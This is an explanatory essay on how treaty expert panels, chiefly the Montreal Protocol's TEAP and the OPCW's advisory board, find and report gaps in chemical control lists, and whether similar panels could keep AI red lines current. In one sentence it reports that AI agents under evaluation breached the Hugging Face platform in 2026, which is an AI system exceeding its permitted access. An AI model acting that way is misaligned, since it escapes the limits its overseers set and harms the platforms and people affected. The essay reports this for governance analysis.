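# Scientific advisory panels as the trigger for updating control lists, and whether one could serve AI red lines

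## Control lists, the gaps in them, and the panels that watch for gaps

A control list is the part of a treaty or law that names the items to which its restrictions or inspections apply. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, lists industrial gases whose production and consumption governments must cut on a timetable. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three lists of toxic chemicals and their ingredients, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and where much of the inspection takes place. A list stays the same until governments change it, but chemists and manufacturers keep making new substances, some of which cause the harm a treaty is meant to prevent without being on its list. Both treaties have standing panels of experts who, among other duties, can tell governments what is missing from a list.

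People who write red lines for AI (prohibitions on a behaviour or use that should hold without exception) will face the same difficulty, probably sooner, because AI changes faster than industrial chemistry. Two international expert groups already assess AI for governments. The older panels' record on chemicals offers some evidence of whether either group could keep red lines up to date.

### Why treaties name items

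People who are not scientists do much of the daily work under a treaty. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, by Rautenbach and Kumar of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), describes what happens once a chemical is on a schedule. A government may send a Schedule 1 chemical such as sarin or ricin only to another member state, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Both governments must notify the Secretariat of the OPCW, which implements the Convention, at least 30 days ahead. Each then reports the transfer in a yearly declaration, giving the chemical's name, structural formula, quantity, recipient and purpose.

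Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with ordinary commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing, and triethanolamine, used in cosmetics and cement. Governments declare yearly totals for these chemicals, and the Secretariat compares one country's exports with another's imports and writes to both when the figures disagree. They disagree often enough that Rautenbach and Kumar call it a long-standing issue. The causes they list are customs officers who do not know the rules, different ways of counting mixtures, and confusion over units of weight. These mismatches occur even when everyone is counting the same named chemical, so it is hard to see how the comparison could work without names.

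Customs services need listed chemicals identified by code, because they sort traded goods by the numerical codes of an international scheme called the Harmonized System. Before the Convention took effect, its preparatory commission asked for separate codes for the chemicals on the schedules. The Customs Co-operation Council (1999), the intergovernmental body for customs, recognised that changing the Harmonized System would take several years, and recommended that countries add subdivisions for these chemicals to their own statistical codes in the meantime. Even a prompt change to a control list may therefore take some time to reach customs officers.

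### How a list comes to have gaps

A gap is an item or practice that causes the harm a rule aims at but lies outside the rule's list or definitions. Substitutes are a common source of gaps. When the Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), manufacturers turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage the ozone layer, though less, and in 1992 governments agreed to control those too. Industry then replaced HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026), HFCs do not threaten ozone but warm the climate strongly, and governments brought them under the Protocol in 2016. HFCs fit this definition of a gap less well because they cause a different harm from the one the treaty first addressed, so governments had to widen the treaty's aim as well as its list. But as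 with HCFCs, restricting one gas created demand for an unlisted replacement.

Variants of a listed chemical are harder to spot. The Montreal Protocol does not explicitly list every isomer (a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement) of the HFCs it controls, and governments meeting in 2024 left this question for future meetings, according to the research institute IISD. The chemical weapons schedules have a similar problem with registry numbers, the catalogue numbers chemists use to identify substances. Sarin made with an unusual isotope of one of its elements may have a different number from ordinary sarin, or none, so a clerk who checked only numbers would let it through. According to the OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the organization's own experts recommended treating all such forms, and all stereoisomers (molecules that differ only in how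 their atoms are arranged in space), as belonging to the same schedule as the parent chemical.

One way to reduce gaps is to write entries for whole families of chemicals. The entry that covers sarin describes a molecular skeleton with interchangeable parts, including a carbon chain of up to ten atoms, so it also covers a great many chemicals that nobody has ever made. But broad entries can cover too much. The drafters of one family entry in Schedule 2 had to exempt an insecticide, fonofos, by name. Broad entries can also still miss dangerous chemicals. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a relative of the Novichok nerve agents that governments had added to Schedule 1 about two months earlier, and the new entries did not cover it. Kelle, in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, concludes from the case that "no list, no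 matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

New methods and new uses open a different kind of gap. A rule that named a production process would miss the same poison made another way. A rule written with one kind of user in mind may fit another badly. For example, Kelle notes that the diplomats who negotiated most of the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1980s were thinking mainly of war between states, and the treaty's text does not mention terrorists.

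Some gaps are deliberate. A published list shows anyone who wants to evade it what to avoid. According to *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*, the Soviet designers of the Novichok family relied on the agents' novelty to evade the controls of the time. Those controls predated the Convention's schedules, so the designers were not working around the present list. The case is still a reason to expect that the people best placed to know of a gap may hide it.

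### Banning by purpose

Besides its schedules of listed chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a general prohibition, a ban defined by purpose or effect that covers an item whether or not any list names it. Under Article II, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception holds only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm humans or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production, so a chemical made by a new route still falls within the definition.

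Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, has many industrial uses and is on none of the three schedules, but it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody releases it to hurt people, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. The same reasoning applies to a chemical that no one has invented yet.

The ban therefore also covers weapons made from chemicals missing from the schedules. A government that makes an unlisted nerve agent as a weapon breaks the Convention, but it avoids the routine declarations, notices and inspections required for scheduled chemicals, which might have exposed the work early. Omissions matter more under the Montreal Protocol, which has no general prohibition, so an ozone-depleting gas outside its lists is uncontrolled.

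A ban by purpose never goes out of date, but lists are still useful because a shipping label doesn't show what a chemical will be used for. Kelle asks how anyone charged with compliance is to know whether a chemical is scheduled, or whether its owner means to use it as a weapon. A chemist can compare a molecular structure with the list's family descriptions. This is impractical for most officials, and software that makes the comparison still needs work before non-chemists can use it routinely. The list and the ban make up for each other's weaknesses, but someone has to keep updating the list so that it stays close to what the ban covers.

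AI rules can be written as general prohibitions or as control lists. "No AI system may help a person build a biological weapon" is a general prohibition. A control list would name specific capabilities and set a test and a threshold score for each. Developers and inspectors could apply such a list routinely, but it would start to go out of date immediately.

### Detection, advice and trigger

Governments update a treaty's control list, although people often say its scientists do. A scientific panel can contribute in any of three ways.

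Detection means noticing a gap in the list and gathering enough evidence to describe it. Advice means reporting the gap to those who can act, perhaps with a recommendation, but they are free to do nothing. A trigger is a finding that obliges a named body to consider revising the list, though the body can still refuse to revise it. A panel may be excellent at detection and have no trigger, which is hard for an outsider to tell from its reports alone.

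The Montreal Protocol has three assessment panels, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty's members. One covers atmospheric science, another covers environmental effects, and the third is the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). According to the Secretariat's *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP)*, this panel dates from 1990 and supplies technical information at the members' request. The Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP)* allow it to present policy-relevant information but not to recommend policies.

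The OPCW's equivalent is the Scientific Advisory Board, whose independent experts advise the Director-General. The Board may suggest that governments consider changing the schedules, but according to Kelle, only a formal proposal from a member state starts the Convention's procedure for changing them.

The older of the two groups that assess AI produces the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The newer group is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and was established by a General Assembly resolution in August 2025. Its first thematic brief dealt with the summer 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was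 evaluating. The panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports that the problem for governance is moving from AI models to AI agents. This finding comes close to detecting a gap, because a rule that listed only models could miss harm that arises from what agents do together and from the systems around them.

### Five conditions

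The argument to test against these panels is that a panel closes gaps only if all of the following hold:

1. It can see them.
2. It may raise them unasked.
3. Someone must then decide.
4. The decision binds soon.
5. Its judgement is independent of those regulated.

A panel first needs a way to observe what it is supposed to report. The Montreal Protocol has an advantage here because its scientists can measure the air. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 governments discussed a persistent mismatch between the HFC-23 emissions that countries declare and the amount that instruments detect. HFC-23 is already on the control list, so the mismatch is not a gap in the sense used here, but a panel that had only the declarations would not have known about it. Governments at the same meeting failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

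A panel that sees a gap may still have to wait for a request to study it. In July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Lesotho asked for further assessment of nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol's controls, and then withdrew the proposal. If experts could work only on request, the withdrawal would have stopped them from assessing it further. An own-initiative power solves this problem by letting a panel report on matters nobody has asked about.

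Without a duty to decide, governments can put off acting on a finding indefinitely and never have to defend a refusal. They put off a decision on the HFC isomers from one meeting to the next.

A decision to update a control list can also take years to take effect. Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment, which tightens controls on a substance already listed, takes effect automatically. Adding a substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments agreed the HFC amendment in 2016 and it entered into force in January 2019, but by July 2026 only 173 of the 198 parties had ratified it. For AI, even a wait of two or three years could defeat the purpose, because the systems that prompted the decision would be obsolete by then. The UN panel raised a related worry in its preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report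 on AI governance* (2026). Policymakers need scientific evidence, but clear evidence may come only after the chance to act has passed. Any delay in getting that evidence would add to the legal delay.

Independence matters to everything before it, since a captured panel, roughly one that leans toward the companies or governments it assesses, may look in the wrong places or describe a gap as trivial. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Independence is also in tension with sight, because the people who know most about a technology tend to work for whoever makes it.

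A panel closes a gap only if all five conditions are met, so moderate weakness in each can greatly reduce the number of gaps it closes. If a panel met each condition 80% of the time and the failures were unrelated, it would close about a third of the gaps (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The failures probably are related, so this figure is only an illustration.

A gap may close even when the five conditions are not all met, because a government alarmed by somebody's use of the gap can supply the missing step itself. Governments changed the chemical weapons schedules in 2019, for the first time since 1997, although no panel could oblige them to. A nerve-agent attack in England had given several of them a reason to propose the change. The five conditions are what a panel would need to close a gap before anyone uses it.

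## How the ozone treaty's expert panels learn of a new threat

The long record of the Montreal Protocol's expert panels can be used to test the first two conditions, that a panel can see a gap and that it may raise one without being asked. The panels can learn of a new ozone-depleting chemical from a government, a panel member who knows the industry, or instruments that sample the air. Governments and industry experts mostly know what producers have told them. Air measurements don't depend on producers' reports, and in the two best-documented cases they contradicted the official figures.

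### Who sits on TEAP

The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* set the size of the panel (TEAP) at 18 to 22 members, including two or three co-chairs. Standing technical options committees do much of the work, each with about 20 experts covering one group of uses. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* names five of them: foams; fire suppression; the fumigant methyl bromide; medical and chemical uses; and refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. Committees can be much larger than 20, and TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), a report on HFC-23, lists 39 people on the medical and chemicals committee. TEAP can also appoint a task force for a specific, short-lived question, normally for no more than a year.

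More than 150 people serve in all. TEAP told delegates in 2025 that the work is strictly voluntary and that it is hard to keep experts committed for long, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

Governments nominate TEAP's members and, at their yearly meeting, appoint them for renewable terms of up to four years. Each committee's co-chairs choose the other members, after consulting TEAP and the governments concerned. About half the places should go to experts from developing countries. Current government representatives may not serve, and members take no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. Many members do work for companies, however, and have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

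TEAP and its committees meet without observers and write their reports by consensus, but the reports must reflect any minority views. TEAP reviews a committee's final report and may attach comments, but it can correct only editorial or factual errors, and only if the committee's co-chairs agree. A committee's finding should therefore reach governments even if senior members of TEAP dislike it.

### What TEAP may raise unasked

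Article 6 of the Protocol requires governments to assess their control measures at least every four years, using available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene the panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels report within a year of being convened. The rest of TEAP's work comes from requests. Its terms of reference allow it to make recommendations only when governments specifically ask for them, and bar it from judging the merit of any country's plans or regulations.

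Read literally, these terms do not let TEAP act on its own initiative. But some requests are so broad and regular that they nearly do. The Ozone Secretariat's table of requests includes one from 1999 for a yearly report on "any important new developments". It also includes one from 2017 for a report every four years on the production and consumption of HFCs that are missing from the control list but warm the climate at least as much as the weakest HFC on it. The 2017 request is in effect a regular search for gaps in the list. A panel with standing requests like these rarely needs permission to pass on information, though it still needs permission to recommend anything.

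### Reports from governments

Governments first relied on one another to report new chemicals that might damage ozone. Under *Decision IX/24*, which they adopted at their yearly meeting in 1997 and the Ozone Secretariat published, any government may report an unlisted substance that it believes could deplete ozone and is likely to be produced in substantial quantities. The Secretariat forwards the report to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) and to the Scientific Assessment Panel, which covers atmospheric science and assesses how much damage the substance could do.

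This route had an early success. In 1998, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/8* called on all governments to discourage the production and marketing of one such chemical, bromochloromethane. In 1999, two years after opening the route, the governments agreed to add it to the treaty's controls.

The measure of damage is a substance's ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the ozone loss that a tonne of it causes divided by the loss from a tonne of CFC-11. For a gas that lives long enough to spread through the whole atmosphere, scientists can approximate it with a short formula:

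ODP ≈ (T / T₁₁) × (F / F₁₁) × (M₁₁ / M) × (Cl + 60 Br) / 3

T is the gas's atmospheric lifetime, F is the fraction of its chlorine and bromine that it releases in the stratosphere, and M is its molecular weight. The subscript 11 marks the values for CFC-11. Cl and Br are the numbers of chlorine and bromine atoms in the molecule, and the 3 is the number of chlorine atoms in CFC-11. A bromine atom destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom.

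HCFC-124, for example, has almost the same molecular weight as CFC-11, but it has one chlorine atom instead of three and lasts 5.9 years in the atmosphere instead of 52. These differences alone would give it an ODP of about 0.04 (5.9/52 × 1/3). The published value is 0.022, because HCFC-124 also releases a smaller fraction of its chlorine in the stratosphere.

The formula works badly for gases that break down within weeks. The share that reaches the stratosphere depends on the place and season of release, so scientists give a range. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1005/2009* (2009) lists the solvent n-propyl bromide at 0.02 to 0.10.

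Chemists can estimate a molecule's ozone depletion potential (ODP) before anyone has released a significant amount of it. They can measure several of the inputs in a laboratory, such as how fast the molecule reacts and which wavelengths of light break it apart. The ozone treaty has this advantage because the harm follows from a few measurable properties of the molecule.

The weak point is that the company producing a new substance makes the preliminary estimate of its ozone-depletion potential (ODP). The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/5*, from 2001, describes the procedure. The Secretariat keeps a public list of new substances that governments have reported. If a company produces one of them, the Secretariat asks the government of the company's country to request a preliminary ODP assessment from the company, along with any toxicity data it has. Governments are to encourage the company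 to finish within a year and then report the outcome of the request to the Secretariat. The Scientific Assessment Panel reviews the result and can recommend a more detailed study.

The company therefore makes the first estimate of how harmful its own product is, and nothing in the procedure compels it to do so. The Scientific Assessment Panel designs the method, which is one safeguard. Another chemist with the same data should be able to repeat the calculation, so a dishonest answer is risky. A company that never answers, or a government that never reports the substance, runs much less risk.

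The current rule gives TEAP more responsibility for reporting new substances. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/15*, from 2018, governments replaced their earlier instructions on how often TEAP should review possible new substances. They asked it to tell them if it identifies a previously unreported substance that may be produced in substantial quantities. TEAP can do this without a new request, so for this one purpose it has something close to a power to act on its own initiative.

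Both tests in the rule leave some substances out. One test excludes any substance that somebody has already reported, even if production later rises sharply. Governments dealt with n-propyl bromide separately, asking TEAP to report on it only if the panel has "new compelling information". Nitrous oxide, which scientists have known about for decades, also seems to fall outside the wording. The other test, whether production is likely to be substantial, requires forecasting a market, usually with the help of people who work in it.

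Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the 2018 rule on new substances works. TEAP (2026) lists the decisions that its latest progress report responds to, and the 2018 rule is not among them. There may have been nothing to report, but the list would look the same if everyone had missed a new chemical.

### What committee members know

Governments chose industry experts for TEAP's committees partly because the committees need members who know what factories are making and what their customers want. The medical and chemicals committee includes people from the chemical producers AGC, Chemours, Koura and Orbia, and from drug companies such as AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline, which use controlled gases in inhalers. It also includes academics, officials and independent consultants. The committee's subgroup of chemical experts drafted TEAP's 2026 report on HFC-23.

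Members like these can recognise that a new process will need an unfamiliar solvent, or that a supposed use for a chemical makes no commercial sense. Anyone else may also offer TEAP information, but it cannot force companies to show it their records. Cooling Post reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, argues that TEAP cannot fully trace the sources of HFC-23 because industry confidentiality limits its data. Appointing better experts would not fix this lack of access.

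### How monitoring stations found the CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 in aerosols, refrigeration and insulating foam. The Protocol required developed countries to stop producing it by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. CFC-11 was on the control list throughout, so the unreported production that followed broke existing rules rather than exploiting a gap in them. The case is still the best available test of whether anyone can detect such production.

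*Report on Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), written for the Scientific Assessment Panel, reconstructs the case. Two networks measure the gas at remote sites around the world. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs instruments at five sites and collects weekly flasks of air at twelve. The Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE) has nine stations with identical instruments and three affiliated sites. The two networks' CFC-11 readings agree to within about 0.5%. Both networks grew out of measurements that began in the 1970s, a decade before the treaty, so they were not built to monitor compliance with it.

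Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration fell by only 0.8% a year, because leaks from old foam and equipment replaced the other 1.2%. The fall then slowed to about 0.5% a year, which means emissions were replacing 1.5%. By this rough arithmetic, emissions had risen by a quarter.

The first published estimate was close to that. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues used NOAA's data to estimate emissions in 2014–2016 at 67,000 tonnes a year, 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes above the 2002–2012 average. The Scientific Assessment Panel's regular assessment that year added the AGAGE data and confirmed the rise, but put it nearer 10,000 tonnes a year.

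Montzka's group had to rule out explanations that did not involve new production. Neither faster leakage from old products nor a shift in air circulation could easily account for the change. Volcanoes could not explain it either, because air trapped in polar snow from before industry made CFC-11 contains no measurable amount of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, from 1.8 parts per trillion in 2012 to 2.9 in 2014–2017, which pointed to a source in the north. The most likely explanation was new production, at least some of it in East Asia.

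Remote stations are good for measuring global averages because they are far from any factory, but that distance also makes it hard to tell where a gas came from. Scientists traced part of the CFC-11 increase using the Gosan station on South Korea's Jeju Island, which is downwind of industrial East Asia and catches plumes of polluted air. The CFC-11 in those plumes held steady from 2008 to 2012 and rose from 2013 to 2017. By combining such readings with models of how the wind carries gas, scientists estimated that emissions from eastern China had risen by 7,000 ± 4,000 tonnes a year, or about 60% (± 40 percentage points) of the global increase. Nobody has confidently located the source of the rest, and few regions have a station suited to finding it.

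Governments responded in November 2018 by asking both panels to investigate. TEAP appointed a task force, which issued its final report the following September (TEAP 2019). TEAP mainly contributed knowledge of the market. It found that the new CFC-11 was most likely used in insulating foam. This matters for the ozone layer because foam holds much of the gas and releases it over many years, and monitoring stations cannot detect CFC-11 that is still inside foam. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that new production may have added as much as 112,000 tonnes to this stock in eastern China.

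TEAP's inventory of old products also gave the scientists a second baseline for expected emissions. Unexpected emissions for 2012–2019 total about 120,000 tonnes when measured against the earlier emissions trend, and 440,000 tonnes when measured against TEAP's estimate of leaks from old products. The measurements left little doubt that something was wrong, but the size of the violation depended on a contested estimate of expected emissions.

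Emissions fell quickly once the finding was public. In 2019 they were 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes lower than the year before, roughly back to their 2008–2012 level. Eastern China also accounted for about 60% of that drop. The timing suggests that exposure helped but doesn't prove it. Because the episode was short, it should delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by only 0.5 to 3.1 years. The 2018 assessment had warned of a delay of about 20 years over the poles if emissions stayed high.

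No amendment was necessary, and no panel had to persuade governments that CFC-11 was harmful. Working scientists noticed the change before the panels did, in data they were already collecting, and published it without being asked. The panel's earlier projections had helped show that the level of the gas was falling too slowly. Even so, the scientists' findings were published about five years after emissions first rose.

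In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, governments limited the foams committee's regular reporting to once every two years, unless they have a specific need for more. That saves volunteers' time but also means fewer routine reports on foams, the use to which TEAP traced the CFC-11.

### The HFC-23 that nobody can account for

HFC-23 is mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as non-stick coatings. IISD describes HFC-23 as the longest-lived and most potent greenhouse gas among the HFCs. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories can capture and destroy it, and the 2016 amendment on HFCs requires governments to ensure they do so as far as practicable.

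According to TEAP, governments declared that factories generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 and let 1,003 tonnes escape. China declared 938 tonnes of these emissions. TEAP estimated that other sources emitted up to 1,000 tonnes from making the raw materials for fluoropolymers, about 70 from other chemical manufacturing, and a few dozen from the use of HFC-23 as an ingredient and from impurities in HCFC-22. Allowing generous margins, it put the total from all known sources at 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes a year.

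Emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements are 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes a year, four to nine times TEAP's total. They have fallen from a peak of 17,000 tonnes in 2018 and 2019 but have been flat since 2022. The uncertainty in the atmospheric estimate is far too small to explain the difference, and TEAP found no missing source that would. About 10,000 tonnes a year remain unexplained, which has roughly the warming effect of 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

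TEAP's account of known sources looked sound when each source was checked separately, but the total was far too low. This is the strongest argument for independent physical measurement. Because it never relies on what producers report, it can show that an estimate is wrong even when everyone who contributed to it is competent and believes the data.

TEAP writes only that a question arises about whether the declared data are complete. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, a scientific paper based on the same kind of measurement, concludes more bluntly that countries have not destroyed as much of the gas as they reported. It also estimates that emissions from eastern China, the world's largest producer of HCFC-22, were well above what was declared for 2020–2022. TEAP may be more cautious partly because its terms of reference bar it from judging national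 plans or regulations.

Governments have been just as careful. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that at the governments' November 2025 meeting, the panels put the gap at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year. TEAP noted that the gap had opened around 2015, when a market that paid companies to destroy HFC-23 ended, but called any link speculative. One delegation wanted the panels to give more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region. The final text named none and asked both panels for another update, though some delegates questioned the point of requesting the same report again.

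That update was TEAP's September 2026 report, which left the 10,000 tonnes unexplained. In November 2026 governments encouraged one another to voluntarily share emissions data derived from air measurements, and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis. The panels have now described the problem several times, but its cause is still unknown.

### Where there are no stations

A global network can show that somebody is emitting a gas. Locating the source usually takes a station a few hundred kilometres downwind, and much of the world has none. In 2025 an advisory committee on ozone research presented ten locations where new stations would help. Governments set aside $100,000 for work on possible sites during 2026, with the voluntary participation of the countries concerned. Talks in November 2026 ended without agreement on who would run the stations and pay for them, who could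 see the data, and who would be liable if something went wrong.

Access to data is a problem even where stations exist. Chipperfield and colleagues list four stations in East Asia that measure CFC-11 continuously: one in China, two in Japan, and Gosan. When they wrote, only Gosan's data were in the public data centres.

Atmospheric monitoring has limits that more stations would not remove. It can detect a gas only after it has escaped, whereas a laboratory can estimate the gas's ozone depletion potential before a factory opens. Monitoring also works best for gases already on the list, because scientists know what to look for and can compare their readings with declared figures, which may not exist for an unlisted gas. Measurements could show that an unlisted gas was in the air and increasing, but the panels would still need chemists to assess how harmful it was and market experts to identify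 who might be making it.

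## Why some ozone findings never led to controls

Governments could respond to the CFC-11 finding without changing the law. For an unlisted chemical, they first have to agree on a control, which then has to take legal effect. Several times since 1997, the Protocol's experts have pointed to a source of ozone loss outside the controls, and governments have not added it. In most of these cases governments never agreed on a control, so the slow process of giving one legal effect does not explain why the source remains uncontrolled.

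### Adjustment and amendment

Governments can tighten the controls on a listed substance through an adjustment, under Article 2 of the Protocol. A government proposes a change, such as an earlier phase-out date or a corrected ozone-depleting potential, and the Secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the yearly meeting. If governments try and fail to reach consensus there, they can vote, and the change passes with two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of both the developing countries and the others. Six months after the UN notifies the parties, the change binds all of them, including any that voted against it, so a proposal can become law in about a year.

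Adding a new substance requires an amendment rather than an adjustment. The European Commission's *Considerations on Expedited Procedures for Listing New Ozone-Depleting Substances as Controlled Substances* (2003), which argues for a faster method, describes the steps. The first two resemble those for an adjustment: six months' notice, then adoption by consensus or a two-thirds vote. But each country must then ratify the amendment through its own national process, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Under the Vienna Convention, the Protocol's parent treaty, an amendment by default takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties ratify it. Governments have usually lowered this threshold to 20 ratifications, after which the amendment binds only the countries that have ratified it.

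The study compiled the record of the first four amendments:

| Amendment | Substances added | Adopted | In force | Parties by February 2003 (of 184) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | More CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | June 1990 | August 1992 | 164 |
| Copenhagen | HCFCs, hydrobromofluorocarbons, methyl bromide | November 1992 | June 1994 | 144 |
| Montreal | None | September 1997 | November 1999 | 90 |
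| Beijing | Bromochloromethane | December 1999 | February 2002 | 46 |

Three of the four amendments took about 26 months to enter into force, even with the lower ratification threshold. Governments had hoped that the Beijing Amendment would take effect in January 2001, but it did not have the required 20 ratifications by then. More than three years after its adoption, it bound only a quarter of the parties. The United States, China, India, France and Brazil were among those not yet bound.

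According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 197 of the 198 parties have now accepted all four of these amendments. The latest amendment, the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, had 176 ratifications by 18 November 2026, ten years after its adoption, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

### The wait before a proposal

The European Commission's study found another delay, which occurs before governments have a proposal to consider. The Protocol requires an assessment before governments add a substance, and in practice that meant waiting for one of the panels' reports, which came out every four years. The Scientific Assessment Panel settled the scope of its 1998 assessment in December 1995. It would consider a substance only after a peer-reviewed journal had published an analysis of it, and the research for such an analysis took at least two to six months. A chemical first noticed after about October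 1995 could therefore miss the 1998 assessment and have to wait for the next one, in 2002. According to the study, the delay could be seven years or more.

This was a worst case. Governments could ask for a special assessment at any time, although they had not paid for any beyond the regular ones. They have since told TEAP to report new substances as it finds them, so they should learn of a chemical sooner. The study also includes a much faster case. It dates the first official discussion of bromochloromethane to April 1997, and governments agreed to list the chemical 32 months later, in December 1999. The listing took effect for the first countries less than five years after that discussion.

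### n-Propyl bromide

In the same month, April 1997, TEAP's committee on solvents recommended that another chemical, n-propyl bromide, "be considered urgently by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol". It is used to clean metal parts and clothes and as a carrier for adhesives, according to *n-Propyl Bromide*, a fact sheet from the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts. The committee had seen new ozone-depleting products reach the market before, and suggested that governments consider a mechanism to stop the marketing of similar ones.

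Governments did neither. By April 1999 TEAP was reporting rapid growth in consumption of the solvent and a huge capacity to produce it, according to the European Commission's study. The Ozone Secretariat's *New Substances*, a list of governments' decisions on unlisted chemicals, includes two later decisions on the solvent, from 2001 and 2006. In both, governments asked for more information and did not propose controls. The 2006 decision covered where emissions came from, what alternatives existed and how users might reduce emissions.

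Nearly thirty years after the first warning, n-propyl bromide is still not on the control list. TEAP continues to follow it, but the *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) covers it in less than a page.

National governments are now moving to restrict the solvent because it harms people's health. In December 2022 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that it poses an unreasonable risk of injury to health. In August 2024 the agency proposed a rule that would end all consumer uses except insulation within 15 months of becoming final, and many industrial uses, including dry cleaning, within 18 months (Hannahan, 2026). Factories could still use the solvent for some jobs, such as degreasing metal, with workplace protections. Canada is considering its own measures, also on health grounds (Environment and Climate Change Canada and Health Canada, *Risk Management Approach*,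 2026). These steps may reduce emissions, but they do not show that the 1997 warning about ozone was right.

### Halon-1202

Halon-1202 is far more potent, with an estimated ozone-depleting potential of 1.25 (CFC-11's is 1). According to the European Commission's study, this was higher than the values for 72 of the 96 substances then on the control list. In August 1998 a government pointed out that the Protocol did not control halon-1202.

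By July 2002 governments had officially reported five unlisted substances to the Secretariat, including halon-1202 and n-propyl bromide. When the study appeared in February 2003, none of the five was on the control list, and nobody had started the amendment procedure for several of them. None is on the list today. The last ozone-depleting substance that governments agreed to add was bromochloromethane, in 1999.

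### The faster route that governments dropped

Governments knew that their procedure was slow. At the 1999 meeting where they adopted the Beijing Amendment, they also agreed, in *Decision XI/20*, to keep considering ways to add and remove substances faster. Two years later, in *Decision XIII/6*, they asked the Ozone Secretariat to compile examples from other treaties, and it reported in 2002.

The European Commission's study built on that report and found that eight other environmental agreements used an opt-out procedure, under which a list change binds every party that does not object within a set time. Countries rarely objected. The study also argued that the Protocol's own adjustments were a precedent, since governments had already accepted that tighter controls on listed substances could bind them without ratification. It proposed only that governments agree a faster method was desirable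 and set up a working group to design one.

The effort to speed up listing seems to have lapsed. The Secretariat's list of decisions on new substances has no later entry on it, and adding a substance still requires an amendment and ratification. One obstacle was that Article 2 of the treaty specifies this slow procedure, so governments would probably have needed another amendment to replace it. Until every country had ratified that amendment, some would have been under the new procedure and others under the old one.

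A faster procedure would have helped with substances that governments had already agreed to control, for instance by binding more countries to the bromochloromethane controls sooner. It would not have led to controls on n-propyl bromide unless governments had first agreed to list it.

### Feedstocks

The Protocol can also miss emissions of chemicals that are on its list. Its definition of production leaves out any amount used entirely as feedstock, the raw material for making another chemical. This exemption makes sense as long as the process consumes the feedstock and almost none leaks out.

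Recent findings suggest that feedstock emissions are substantial. *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) describes work by Reimann and an international team, who compared the very low emission rates that scientists originally assumed with rates based on current measurements. Under the original assumption, the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state in about 2066. The team calculated that recovery will take about seven years longer if feedstock emissions stay at their current level. Reimann expects feedstock use to keep growing for at least the next few years. TEAP's medical and chemicals committee told governments in July 2026 that the recent growth in feedstock emissions comes mainly from rising demand for tetrafluoroethylene and hexafluoropropylene.

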